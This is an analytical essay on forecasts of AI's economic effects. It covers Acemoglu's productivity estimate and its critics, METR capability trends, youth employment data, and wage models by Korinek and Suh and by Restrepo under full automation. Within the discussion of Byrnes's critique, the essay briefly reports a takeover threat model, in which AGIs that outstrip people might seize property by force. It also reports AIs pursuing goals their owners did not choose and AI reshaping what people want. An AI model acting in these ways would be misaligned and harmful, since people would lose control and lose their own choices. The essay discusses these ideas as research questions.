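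The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online calculator, lists both sets of inputs alongside those that Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) used in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, the paper behind Anthropic's scenarios. In their modest scenario, AI affects 20 percent of tasks, people use it in 20 percent of the instances of those tasks, and TFP rises by 0.7 percent over six years. In their extreme scenario, AI affects half of all tasks, people use it in 60 percent of instances, productivity more than doubles in each of those instances, and TFP rises by 13.4 percent. The modest scenario is close to Acemoglu's forecast. To that extent, the two camps use the same method but disagree about its inputs.

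### The assumption that AI stays as it is

The main reply to Acemoglu is that forecasts like his hold AI's abilities fixed and model only how firms adopt it. This is slightly unfair to his estimate of the share of tasks exposed to AI, which allows for software that nobody had yet built. But the criticism applies fully to his estimate of cost savings, because the writing experiment used GPT-3.5 on tasks meant to take 20 to 30 minutes and the programming experiment used a tool based on GPT-3.

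The assumption matters more in longer forecasts. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) projects that AI will make the economy 1.5 percent larger by 2035 and 3.7 percent larger by 2075, with growth returning to its trend once adoption levels off. The forecasters warn that new developments in AI could change their estimates significantly. The 2075 figure would be right only if half a century of new models added very little to what AI can do.

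Acemoglu looks only ten years ahead, which makes the assumption easier to defend, but critics object to the cutoff too. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen complained that Acemoglu had excluded gains from better science because they might come too late. Cowen argued that if many of the gains arrive in years 10 to 15, Acemoglu's paper is misleading even if every sentence in it is defensible. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, begins with the four channels through which Acemoglu says AI could raise productivity. Acemoglu estimates only two of them, automation and help with tasks that people still do.

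Acemoglu leaves out AI's effect on science, and Korinek and colleagues' results give him some unexpected support. In their model, faster research adds well under 1 percent to labor productivity by 2030, even in the extreme scenario, because research still depends on physical work such as experiments. They call this a likely lower bound, since the model omits some of the feedback between research and automation. Still, it suggests that for a forecast to 2030 or so, leaving out science is a much smaller mistake than underestimating how many tasks AI will be able to do.

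### Slow diffusion

Even if AI improves quickly, firms may take a long time to make good use of it. The standard example is electricity, which Aghion and Bunel say took about thirty years to raise productivity in Europe and the United States. Early factories ran all their machines off a single rotating shaft, turned first by water and later by steam. Owners who bought a dynamo at first used it to turn the same shaft, so the machines stayed where they were. In the 1910s, small electric motors let each machine run independently. Owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, which led to the assembly line, and productivity rose sharply.

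Acemoglu makes a similar point about computers. Firms that adopt a new technology first have to spend time and money reorganizing, so measured productivity may stay flat or dip before it rises, a pattern economists call the J-curve. He cites a 1997 paper that put the flat part at 20 years or more for digital technologies. If AI follows the same path, even his own estimates of its cost savings are too high for the next decade.

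The analogy is less useful for predicting when the gains will arrive. Aghion and Bunel count from the 1990s, when AI researchers turned from hand-written rules to machine learning, and conclude that the gains should arrive in the next few years. A thirty-year delay counted from the release of ChatGPT would end in 2052. By their comparison, AI will add 1.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth if it matches the electricity boom of the 1920s, and 0.8 if it matches the American computer boom around 2000. Both booms ended, and growth then fell below its earlier rate.

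AI may also spread faster than electricity did, because using a chatbot doesn't require rewiring a building. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months of its launch. A sufficiently capable AI could also do some of the reorganizing itself, or take over a whole job without much change to the jobs around it. So far, though, firms have adopted AI more slowly than individuals. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by US Federal Reserve staff, finds that adoption is growing rapidly but that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

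Economists can expect AI to spread slowly and still be very optimistic about the technology. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) describe themselves as "extremely bullish on AI" and say that an explosion in its capabilities has already begun. Yet they consider growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years. They think 4 to 5 percent is a more reasonable expectation, and say that this "would already be massive". Acemoglu expects AI to add only about 0.1 percentage points a year to GDP growth, an estimate that slow diffusion doesn't support unless one also accepts his view of what AI can do.

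If firms take decades to adopt AI, the argument from lead time weakens, because economists would still have years to study transformative AI after it arrives. Research on how firms adopt today's systems also becomes more valuable, including to people who expect much better ones. A hospital that struggles to fit a chatbot into its routines may face some of the same problems with an AI doctor.

### What economists can test

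A model of an economy with AGI can follow correctly from its assumptions and still be entirely wrong about the future, and for now economists can't check. If growth fails to take off by 2035, the model's builder can say that AGI came later than expected. Acemoglu's inputs are easier to correct, because economists can survey firms to see whether they use AI for more than 4.6 percent of their work, and can rerun the customer-service experiment with a newer AI model.

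His overall forecast is harder to test. An extra 0.06 or 0.07 percentage points of TFP growth a year is far too small to detect in national statistics, so a large boom could refute the forecast, but those statistics could not confirm it. Experimental results also go out of date quickly. In all three experiments the weaker workers gained most, and in the customer-service study the top fifth of agents did not improve at all. That pattern might last, or it might only mean that the models of the time were worse than the best agents.

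Another reason to study present AI is that companies are choosing now what kind to build. Acemoglu believes the technology could do much more good than his forecast implies if developers focused on giving reliable information to electricians, nurses and teachers. He thinks they are more interested in automating work and making money from personal data. He also worries about products that raise GDP while making people worse off. In one experiment, users would pay an average of $53 a month to keep TikTok or Instagram, but also $19 a month to have everyone they knew, themselves included, stop using it. Extrapolating from this, Acemoglu suggests that manipulative uses of AI could add 2 percent to GDP while reducing welfare by the equivalent of 0.72 percent of consumption. He calls the calculation very speculative, but economists could study such effects in products people already use.

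Despite his low forecast, Acemoglu signed the July 2026 statement calling for urgent preparation. In an October 2026 debate that Gans (2026) collected in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, he agreed that current models have "impressive capabilities" but suggested that AI companies may be creating "distorted intelligence rather than superintelligence". He argued that the right regulations depend on which of the two they are creating.

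### Capabilities, productivity and jobs in late 2026

AI has become more capable since Acemoglu wrote. METR measures AI's abilities by time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that it is doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

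Progress has been less impressive on work that requires judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This pattern is close to the distinction Acemoglu drew in 2024 between easy and hard tasks and supports his argument, although METR finds that models are improving on harder tasks too.

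Benchmarks may also overstate AI's abilities even on tasks with checkable answers. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with what OpenAI and Google report about AI in their own work. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. In Acemoglu's formula, then, the labor saving on suitable tasks has very probably risen well above 27 percent, but it is much less clear how far the share of profitable tasks has grown.

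National productivity statistics show little effect from AI so far. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier, a growth rate at the low end of the range for the past two years. Carollo and colleagues judge that AI's effect on productivity has been small, and attribute the recent pickup to causes that predate the spread of generative AI.

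The evidence on jobs is mixed, especially for young people. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, argues that AI has not materially raised US unemployment (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*, 2026). But Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, in *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the American jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. The Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but it found no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and noted that youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure.

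These findings could be consistent if firms respond to AI by hiring fewer beginners before they dismiss anyone, since national unemployment would then barely change at first. The Canadian result suggests that something else, such as a weak job market for all young people, may explain part of the decline in young employees in exposed jobs. That decline also doesn't measure how much work AI has taken over, because managers may be hiring less in anticipation of what AI will do later.

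Acemoglu's side can claim that four years after the release of ChatGPT, the economy looks much as he said it would. The advocates can reply that AI has improved far beyond the systems on which he based his estimates, and that the economic effects are only delayed. Korinek and colleagues accept that the muted data fit either reading. In their model, nearly all of the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027, so the 2026 statistics would look much the same under each. By 2030, GDP is 1.6 percent higher than it would be without AI in the modest scenario and 32 percent higher in the extreme one.

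## The case that standard economic models understate advanced AI

Most of Acemoglu's critics want him to change his inputs. Another group thinks economists make an earlier mistake in deciding what kind of thing AI is. This group argues that even economists who expect very capable AI understate its effects, because they model it as a better machine and change nothing else.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes this case most bluntly in *Four ways Econ makes people dumber re: future AI*, a post on LessWrong, a forum with a long history of debate about AI risk. Byrnes sets a high bar for AGI, which he defines as a bundle of chips, algorithms, electricity and remotely operated robots that can, without supervision, do what ambitious adults do, such as founding and running companies, doing research and learning new skills. He thinks economics courses teach habits that work well for most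 subjects but fail for AGI.

### Labor or capital?

Byrnes first objects to the terms "labor" and "capital", which classify inputs by whether they are human and carry many unspoken assumptions. One is that capital does nothing until somebody uses it. AGI as Byrnes defines it could start a rival farm on its own, which a tractor cannot do, so he thinks AGI resembles a growing population more than a shipment of tractors.

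*AI and the Economy* (2026) shows AI's effect on a standard graph in two steps. Output first rises along the production function as AI adds to the capital stock, and then the whole curve shifts up as AI raises total factor productivity.

But many growth models already treat AI as workers. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, firms invest in AI workers as they do in machines, so the labor force grows with investment. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) adds a third input, "artificial labour", to physical capital and human labor. Artificial labour does tasks that would otherwise need people, but its owners can accumulate it like capital. Restrepo (2025) goes further and assumes that compute can do all economically valuable work.

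Even a textbook model predicts very fast growth if AI is counted as labor. Cunningham imagines 100 million AIs in the United States, each equal to a human worker, with their number doubling every year. His production function gives labor a weight of two thirds. He calculates that GDP would rise by a third each year, but this is wrong. With 165 million human workers and a fixed stock of capital, output would rise by about 24 percent in the first year, and the rate would approach 59 percent as the AIs came to outnumber people. Technology would also improve faster, because in the standard equation for ideas it grows in proportion to the research workforce. If that workforce grew by 100 percent a year instead of 5, total factor productivity would eventually grow 20 times as fast.

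AI's effects look modest when the modeler counts AI as ordinary capital or assumes it can do only a few tasks, not because of the textbook production function itself. Part of Byrnes's complaint still holds. Artificial labor in the model has an owner, so an AI that founds a company and keeps the profits doesn't fit the model.

### A market with no resting point

Second, Byrnes claims that the market for AGI can't reach an equilibrium. In an ordinary market, say for combine harvesters, each extra machine is worth a little less than the last, because the best fields already have one. Farmers stop buying when the next harvester is worth no more than it costs.

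He thinks two familiar facts rule this out for AGI. The first is that there is no fixed amount of work to share out. When a population grows, the newcomers also start businesses and find new things to do, so an extra worker needn't be worth less. The second is that manufactured goods usually get cheaper as producers gain experience. He concludes that as the number of AGIs grows, the value of each stays about the same while its cost falls.

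Suppose an AI worker produces $60,000 of output a year and costs $50,000 a year when there are a million such workers, and each doubling of their number cuts that cost by 20 percent. With eight million, each costs $25,600. The yearly gain from adding another rises from $10,000 to $34,400, so firms have more reason to build more of them than when they started.

Byrnes cites as a precedent humanity's growth from a few thousand individuals to eight billion people with an $80 trillion economy. His example of fast growth is the cyanobacterium, which is in effect a factory that runs on sunlight and common materials and can build a copy of itself in a day.

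Economists can fairly object to the word "equilibrium". A market can clear every day, with buyers and sellers agreeing on a price, while price and quantity change enormously from year to year. Growth theory is largely about such economies, and Trammell and Korinek's models already include machines that build more machines. If his two facts hold, Byrnes has shown that the market has no price and quantity at which it would settle.

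Shortages of chips and electricity could push costs up. Byrnes replies that designers will work around shortages, and that no rare material is essential, since human brains run on sugar, water and oxygen. This is a good argument about what is possible eventually, but it is much weaker for the next ten years, because chip factories and power plants take years to build.

Another objection is that AIs don't buy films or cars, so nobody would buy the extra output. Byrnes responds with the example of Jeff Bezos, who spends about $2 billion a year on rockets. The economy would not collapse if everyone spent money on such ambitious projects instead of consumer goods, and AIs could pursue them too, whether or not their owners chose the goals.

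### GDP, and trade without violence

The third claim is that GDP growth is a poor measure of how much the world changes. If a new technology is cheap, and regulation keeps housing and medicine expensive, most spending will still go to them, so GDP could grow at an ordinary rate even as life became unrecognizable.

This objection to GDP is a problem for anyone who infers from a low growth forecast that little will change. It does not apply to the research agenda of Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, who list GDP's failings themselves and propose other measures. The objection is also hard to reconcile with Byrnes's second claim. If AIs were building factories that built more factories, the construction would count as investment, and GDP would rise sharply.

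Byrnes considers his last claim the most important. Introductory economics courses teach that trade is better than isolation, but they rarely compare trade with killing the other party and taking their property. Violence between rough equals brings heavy losses. But Byrnes expects AGIs to become faster, smarter, better coordinated and more numerous than people, and he thinks the first questions would then be what their motives are and who holds military power, and he is very pessimistic about the answers.

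Most models of wages and growth under AGI are open to this criticism because they assume that AIs produce and people collect the income. The growth model in *The Economics of p(doom)* and Charles Jones's work on extinction risk are exceptions, since neither assumes that humanity survives. Other economists could reasonably answer that they have no expertise in whether AI will turn on people. But then their results hold only if it doesn't, and they should state that condition.

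### Assumptions left over from a human economy

A second LessWrong essay argues more broadly that an economic model reduces an enormously complicated world to perhaps ten numbers and a few equations. According to the essay, the mathematics is usually correct, so nearly all the risk lies in the simplification, which economists learned to do by studying human economies.

The clearest example is property rights, which most models take as given. In practice, owning something often means that a state or company lists you as the owner in a database, and that somebody with enough force is willing to act on that record. The essay cites Trammell's work on how unequal wealth would become once capital could replace labor. That work is vulnerable to this objection, because a forecast that shareholders will own nearly everything in 2100 holds only if courts and police still answer to them.

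Standard models may also understate advanced AI by overlooking that it could change what people want. A five-year-old has wishes of her own, but her parents can change many of them, often just by pointing out consequences or showing her something new. A far more capable AI might be able to do the same to adults. Economists usually judge a policy by how well it gives people what they want, and that test means little if an AI can decide what they want.

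The ability to copy AI weakens the argument that comparative advantage will protect human jobs. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still employs him, because an hour she spends typing is an hour she can't spend on legal work. An AI lawyer can run a second copy of itself to do the typing. To keep his job, the secretary would then have to work for no more than the computing power costs, which could be far below any wage he could live on.

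It is also unclear what would count as consumption if AIs owned assets and spent money on their own goals. Byrnes suspects that this is mostly a question of accounting. On a farm worked by slaves, the workers' food is presumably a cost of production, like fuel for a tractor. If the workers were freed, the same meals would count as consumption, so GDP would rise even though the farm grew no more wheat.

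The essay quantifies the danger. If a result depends on ten assumptions, each 60 percent likely to hold, the chance that all ten hold is 0.6 percent. This calculation is too harsh to apply to every result, because it treats the assumptions as independent and supposes that the failure of any one would overturn the result. If only two of them matter that much, the chance that both hold is 36 percent. For example, the prediction that labor's share of income will shrink doesn't depend on whether AIs also consume.

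So each conclusion needs to be checked separately. Acemoglu's forecast holds up poorly, and both essays single him out. Byrnes accuses him of assuming, without discussion, that nothing far beyond today's language models will appear within ten years. "Without discussion" is a little unfair, since Acemoglu briefly mentions the possibility of a rapid transformation, but he doesn't estimate how likely one is. Korinek is the second essay's main example of an economist who avoids the mistake.

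### Hardware and software

Jakub Growiec, an economist at the SGH Warsaw School of Economics, would drop the division between capital and labor altogether. He first proposed an alternative in 2019, in a working paper called *The Hardware-Software Model*. Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka (2024), in *Hardware and Software*, develop it from a premise borrowed from physics. Making anything takes a physical action and a set of instructions for it. Hardware (X) performs the action and includes machines, computers and human muscle. Software (S) supplies the instructions and includes human thought as well as computer programs and AI. The production function is then

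Output = F(X, S)

where hardware and software are complements. Inside each category, people and machines are rivals. A crane can replace a porter, and a program can replace a clerk.

The standard model with capital and labor is a special case in which machines do all the physical work and people do all the thinking. That was a fair description of an industrial economy, but it doesn't fit an economy in which machines also think.

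A small example shows what the new division changes. Suppose output is 2XS / (X + S), where X is hardware and S is software, so the elasticity of substitution between them is ½. Hardware is the average of machines and human muscle, software is the average of programs and human thought, and all four inputs start at one. In the fourth row, AI programs still need human thought to be useful, so programs and thought are combined by the same formula as X and S.

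| What grows a hundredfold | Can AI replace human thought? | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Either | 1 |
| Machines | Either | 1.96 |
| Programs | Yes | 1.96 |
| Machines and programs | No | 3.8 |
| Machines and programs | Yes | 50.5 |

Improving only machines, or only the programs that instruct them, soon stops helping because each needs the other. If both improve, the outcome depends on whether people still have to do some of the thinking. Growiec (2025), in *The Hardware-Software Framework*, a summary for LessWrong readers, says they still do because some essential mental tasks can't yet be automated. He expects this to change with transformative AI.

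Growiec's framework doesn't produce bigger forecasts by itself. A model with only capital and labor gives an equally wide range, depending on whether capital can replace labor. Growiec more sensibly makes the crucial elasticity the one between human thought and software, but economists still have to estimate it.

His division is more useful for reading history. Growiec and colleagues separate mechanization, in which machines replace muscle, from automation, in which software replaces thought. As far as physical labor is concerned, the three economists write, "we have long gone the way of horses". In this framework, the industrial revolution shows only that workers displaced from physical jobs could move to mental ones. It doesn't show where they go when machines take the mental jobs as well, though people often take comfort from the fact that it created more jobs than it destroyed.

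They also applied the framework to US data from 1968 to 2019. Machines made up a growing share of hardware and programs a growing share of software, and software as a whole grew faster than hardware. Human capital, meaning people's skills and education, still contributed the most to growth, followed by digital software.

They expect growth to accelerate about tenfold. Copying a program costs almost nothing, so software can expand to fill whatever computers exist, and building more computers would eventually be enough to keep the economy growing. But they assume that raw materials, energy and data are free and unlimited, and a skeptic would expect these to run short. Growiec also says his predictions for jobs and incomes hold only if a misaligned AI doesn't cause a catastrophe first. He thinks future growth will most likely not benefit humanity, and has turned to studying that risk.

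### What economists believe about AGI

In a 2025 video interview with *Wired*, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, argued that economists would think more seriously about the economics of AGI if they believed it was as close as AI scientists do, according to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026). At Davos in January 2026, he said he was "constantly surprised" that more professional economists weren't thinking about what happens (World Economic Forum transcript). That May, he admitted to choosing "a little bit provocative" words about AI, partly to create urgency among economists (Axios, *DeepMind CEO*, 2026).

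Hassabis has a point about belief, though he has an obvious interest in people thinking AGI is near, and the NBER had held a conference on the subject four months before Davos. O'Neill and colleagues think GDP forecasts for AI differ so much largely because AI researchers expect AGI and most economists don't. Cunningham's arithmetic fits this, since a standard model produces extraordinary growth once someone assumes AGI. Storyboard18 reported that Google DeepMind was itself advertising for a senior economist to lead research on post-AGI economics.

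One reply to all these critics is that doubt about superintelligence is normal across universities, so economics courses can't be the particular cause. Byrnes agrees that computer scientists and neuroscientists often make the same mistake, but he doesn't accept that the disagreement is only about the next decade. He argues that people routinely discuss the climate in 2100, and that someone who really expected superintelligence within 50 years would treat it as a central fact about the future. This is a strong objection to forecasts as long as Penn Wharton's, which runs to 2075.

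The criticism is weaker against Tyler Cowen, whom Byrnes accuses of not understanding the premise. In the post that Byrnes attacks, Cowen described AI as partly more labor, partly more capital and partly higher total factor productivity. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk at Google DeepMind, Cowen (2026) says he is "completely willing to accept" very powerful AI. He doubts that AGI is a well-defined concept, and sees a continuum instead of a single point. That view is reasonable, but he still needs to say what happens at the far end of the continuum.

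Another reply is that economists have little to contribute on extreme outcomes such as human extinction or a world of abundance, both of which appeared in a chart of possible futures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas published in June 2025. Economics studies how people allocate scarce things, and these outcomes would leave either no people or no scarcity.

The point about extinction is correct but narrow, because people have to decide beforehand how much risk to take, and economists study that kind of trade-off. Some things would also remain scarce amid abundance. Cunningham expects fixed supplies of land, energy and minerals to limit growth even with unlimited artificial workers. Somebody would own those resources, and the price of a house by the sea might matter more than ever. Economists have no data to estimate that price, but they can work out who could afford it under different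 rules about who owns the machines.

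## Whether wages survive full automation

Economists who model full automation mostly find that labor's share of income shrinks toward zero, but they disagree about what happens to wages. In Korinek and Donghyun Suh's model, wages collapse once machines can do everything. In a model by Pascual Restrepo of Yale, workers as a group end up no poorer than before AI.

### The race between automation and investment

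In the working paper *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024, revised 2025), Korinek and Suh rank all human tasks by complexity, measured by how much computation a machine needs to do each one. In their model, machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises exponentially, as computing power has. The share of tasks that machines can do therefore depends on how human work is spread along the scale.

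The law office described earlier had all the computers it needed. In Korinek and Suh's model, computers and other machines are limited, so each newly automated task spreads them more thinly. It also pushes workers into fewer remaining tasks, where each extra person adds less. With an elasticity of substitution of ½ between tasks and overall productivity set to 1, their production function becomes

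Y = 1 / (F²/K + (1−F)²/L)

where Y is output, K is capital and L is labor. With one unit of labor, the wage is (1−F)² × Y². Both formulas apply until F reaches K/(K+L), when each automated task has as much capital as each human task has labor. Beyond that point one more worker is worth the same as one more machine, output is simply K + L, and the wage is 1.

| Automated share F | Output, K = 4 | Labor share, K = 4 | Wage, K = 4 | Wage, K = 16 |
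|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 98% | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 80% | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| 0.7 | 4.7 | 42% | 2.0 | 6.2 |
| 0.8 | 5.0 | 20% | 1.0 | 6.3 |
| 0.9 | 5.0 | 20% | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 20% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

With four units of capital, the wage peaks at about 2.6 when machines do 55 percent of the tasks. It falls back to 1 by the time they do 80 percent, even though a fifth of the tasks still need a person. When machines do 70 percent of the tasks, raising capital from 4 units to 16 triples the wage, from 2.0 to 6.2. But once machines can do every task, the wage is 1 however many machines there are.

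Wages can also fall suddenly. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, capital is ten times as plentiful as labor and tasks are much harder to substitute for one another. Wages climb steeply until machines do about 83 percent of the tasks, then drop by about 85 percent before the share reaches 91 percent, so an economist tracking wages would have little warning of the fall.

### Whether human work runs out

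In the unbounded version of the model, people always have a harder task to move on to. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, wage growth depends on how that fraction compares with the growth rate a fully automated economy could sustain, which is 18 percent a year with the numbers Korinek and Suh chose. When machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks a year, wages grow by 2 percent, much as they have in the past. Wages grow fastest, at 18 percent, when the fraction is 9 percent. At 12 percent, investment can't keep up, and wages grow by 12 percent, more slowly than output. (The 2024 text has labor's share of income converging to one in this case, evidently a slip, since the share must fall toward zero if output grows faster than wages.) Above 18 percent, wages collapse, even though there are always tasks that only people can do.

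An endless supply of hard tasks protects wages only if machines don't automate them too quickly. The safe pace of automation is lower in a less productive economy. If full automation could sustain growth of only 4 percent a year, wages would grow fastest when machines took over 2 percent of the remaining tasks a year and would collapse if they took over more than 4 percent.

Korinek's two AGI scenarios use the bounded version, in which machines eventually exceed the brain's capacity. When automation takes 20 years, wages rise slightly at first and collapse before it is complete. When it takes five years, they collapse after about three. With Korinek and Suh's starting values, the wage is initially about 1.40 and falls to 0.5 after the collapse, a cut of nearly two thirds. The size of the cut depends on those values, but in this version wages must fall unless technology improves in other ways.

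In a fourth scenario, AI quickly takes over a large share of tasks, but a long tail remains out of reach, perhaps for legal or cultural reasons. Wages collapse as they do in the five-year scenario, then recover from about the ninth year, once investors have built enough machines to make workers scarce again. A government that foresaw the recovery would want to lend workers money for a decade, whereas in the bounded scenario it would need to support them permanently. During the collapse, however, it would be hard to tell which of the two scenarios was happening.

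Korinek and Suh also consider workers with different levels of skill. Workers whose most difficult task can be done by machines earn only what it would cost to use a machine instead, while pay keeps rising for a shrinking group of the most skilled. Average wages could therefore stay high long after most people's pay had fallen.

### Land and technology

Korinek and Suh find that workers fare worse when the model includes a fixed factor, such as land, minerals or sunlight, that can't be manufactured. Each new machine has less of it to work with than the last, so investment slows and eventually stops while automation continues. Wages end up equal to the return on capital even if hard tasks never run out. In a simulation where the fixed factor receives 10 percent of income and machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, wages peak after about 10 years, and after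 25 years labor is no longer scarcer than capital.

That result seems hard to reconcile with history, since wages have risen over the past two centuries even though the supply of land was fixed. They rose because technology made each acre and each worker more productive, and the simulation omits such progress. Korinek and Suh add it in a separate extension in which AI also does research. In that extension, wages fall to what a machine earns, but machines keep getting more productive, so wages recover and then rise without limit. With their starting values, productivity would have to become 2.8 times as high for workers to regain their original pay. They expect both forces to operate, but say a model combining them is beyond the paper's scope. Their work therefore gives good reasons to expect wages to fall during a fast transition, but much weaker reasons to think the fall would last.

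### Wages tied to the cost of compute

Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025), a chapter in the NBER volume on transformative AI, assumes that AI can do every kind of work with some finite amount of compute and that the supply of compute grows without limit. He counts the energy and machinery for physical work as part of compute.

He divides work into two kinds. "Bottleneck" work, such as producing energy, moving goods and advancing science, has to expand if the economy is to keep growing. The economy can keep growing without more "supplementary" work, in which he includes crafts, hospitality, customer support and possibly academic economics. Agrawal and colleagues use the earlier names for these categories, "essential" and "accessory" work.

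AI eventually takes on all bottleneck work, because the number of people is limited and any bottleneck left entirely to them would hold back the rest of the economy. From then on, human labor adds to what compute produces instead of multiplying it, and long-run output grows at the same rate as compute. A worker's value equals the cost of the compute needed to replace her, which caps her wage.

Suppose that replacing a bookkeeper takes 10^16 operations per second, the low end of Restrepo's range for a human brain, and that a chip performing 10^15 operations per second rents for $2 an hour. Ten chips could then do her job for $20 an hour, so she could earn no more than that. If her work took 10^18 operations per second, the top of the range, replacing her would cost $2,000 an hour and her job would be safe for now.

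The calculation depends heavily on how much compute a job requires, which nobody knows for most jobs. The bookkeeper's maximum wage is also a poor guide to her standard of living. If the chips rented for 20 cents, that wage would fall to $2, but in an economy run on compute most prices would fall as well. If better software halved the compute needed for every job, each chip would produce twice as much and her wage would buy the same goods as before, whereas halving the compute needed for bookkeeping alone would halve her maximum wage. In the long run, the highest pay in Restrepo's model therefore goes to people whose work takes an unusually large amount of compute compared with everyone else's.

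Labor's share of income shrinks because compute can grow much faster than the human population. Restrepo puts the capacity of the world's computers at about 10^21 operations per second. Eight billion human brains, at 10^16 each, have 80,000 times that capacity, so people might still earn almost all the income even if AI could already do every job. But if compute then doubled every year, their share would fall to half after about 16 years and to 1 percent after about 23.

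Restrepo raises the "possibility" that people might always do some supplementary work. In his model, this happens because so many people are available to do the work that their wages are too low to make automation worthwhile. A waiter, for example, would keep his job because he was cheaper than the compute needed to replace him, and he could lose it if his pay rose. Fortune (2026) reported this possibility as a finding that most human work isn't important enough to automate, which makes it sound more reassuring than it is.

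### Discussants' doubts

In *Discussion* (2025), presented at the NBER conference, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian praised Restrepo for defining AGI in economic terms but doubted several of his results. Neil Thompson, who runs an MIT research group on the cost of computing, and his co-discussants questioned whether compute will keep growing as Restrepo assumes. Annual improvement in processor performance per dollar fell from 48 percent in 1994–2004 to 8 percent in 2008–2013. The kinds of chips used for AI have kept improving for longer, but they face the same physical limits. They also cited the computer-vision study that Acemoglu used, which found that employing people would remain cost-effective for decades even if automation became 50 percent cheaper every year.

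These objections affect timing more than the final outcome. If compute grows slowly, the bookkeeper keeps her premium for longer. The discussants also point out that a shortage of rare minerals could stall growth. Restrepo's main model rules this out by treating compute and human skill as the only scarce inputs.

They think it is far from certain that workers would gain from AGI. When past automation took over the most expert part of a job, wages in that job fell. They also worry that the owners of AI could become so powerful that workers would no longer be paid the value of what they produce, and then no level of productivity would protect wages. Restrepo assumes that workers are paid this value.

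### Why the two models disagree about pay

Restrepo proves that total wages can't end up below their level before AGI. In his thought experiment, some workers move to a zone without AI and produce everything the old way. They would earn at least what they used to, so workers who choose to stay outside the zone must earn at least as much where they are.

The old way, however, means an economy with no compute at all. That is the first row of the wage table above, where machines do nothing and the wage is 1. The wage is also 1 in the last row, full automation, and the two models agree on this comparison. Korinek and Suh start from an economy in between, where machines already do about 61 percent of tasks and workers earn extra because they are scarce. Workers lose that extra pay under full automation.

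Today's workers could not restore their wages by moving to an AI-free zone, because they would need machines. For example, with half of tasks automated and four units of capital, output is 3.2, of which the worker gets 2.56 and each unit of capital earns 0.16. After full automation, a unit of capital can earn 1 elsewhere, so renting four units would cost 4, more than the zone's output of 3.2. Before full automation, workers were well paid partly because machines had no better use.

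Restrepo's own account of the transition includes the same loss. When AI learns the last task a group of workers could do, their scarcity premium disappears and their pay drops. This happens if a lack of software limits automation. If the software already exists but compute is scarce, automation is gradual and total wages rise throughout. Thompson and colleagues expect some tasks to follow each path and want economists to measure how many. AI's recent progress has come from new abilities as well as more chips, so a purely smooth transition seems unlikely.

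Better technology could still raise wages in either model. In the version of Restrepo's model where AI does research, pay rises as fast as technology improves. If ideas get harder to find at about the rate Bloom and his co-authors estimated, compute growing by 30 percent a year would eventually raise wages by 10 percent a year and output by 40 percent. Labor's share of income would still go to zero, but most people would be far richer than today. Whether wages fall in absolute terms thus depends on how much of today's pay comes from scarcity, how fast technology improves after automation, and whether land or minerals become the new constraint.

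### What comparative advantage guarantees

Many economists first respond with comparative advantage, arguing that AI should concentrate on what it does best and leave the rest to humans, just as a lawyer leaves typing to her secretary even if she types faster. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, a podcast episode about Restrepo's chapter, Benzell and Fradkin compare trade between AI and humans to humans trading with ants. They suggest that Restrepo's model can be read as a formal version of the argument.

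Restrepo agrees that people keep some value but disagrees that AI would leave whole areas of bottleneck work to them. As compute expands, a fixed human workforce would become a bottleneck in whatever work it specialized in, so AI would have to do that work too. The AI economy would be like the large country in trade theory, which makes both goods and sets their relative price when its trading partner is far smaller.

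In a simple example, a robot can check 100 invoices or bake 10 loaves in an hour, while a person can check one invoice or bake one loaf. The person should bake, because she gives up one invoice check per loaf while the robot gives up ten. If robots rent for $2 an hour and do both jobs, a loaf costs 20 cents and an invoice check costs 2 cents. She therefore earns 20 cents an hour, which buys either one loaf, as much as she could have baked for herself, or ten invoice checks, when she could have done only one. If no other factors are involved, trading with robots can't make her worse off than being self-sufficient.

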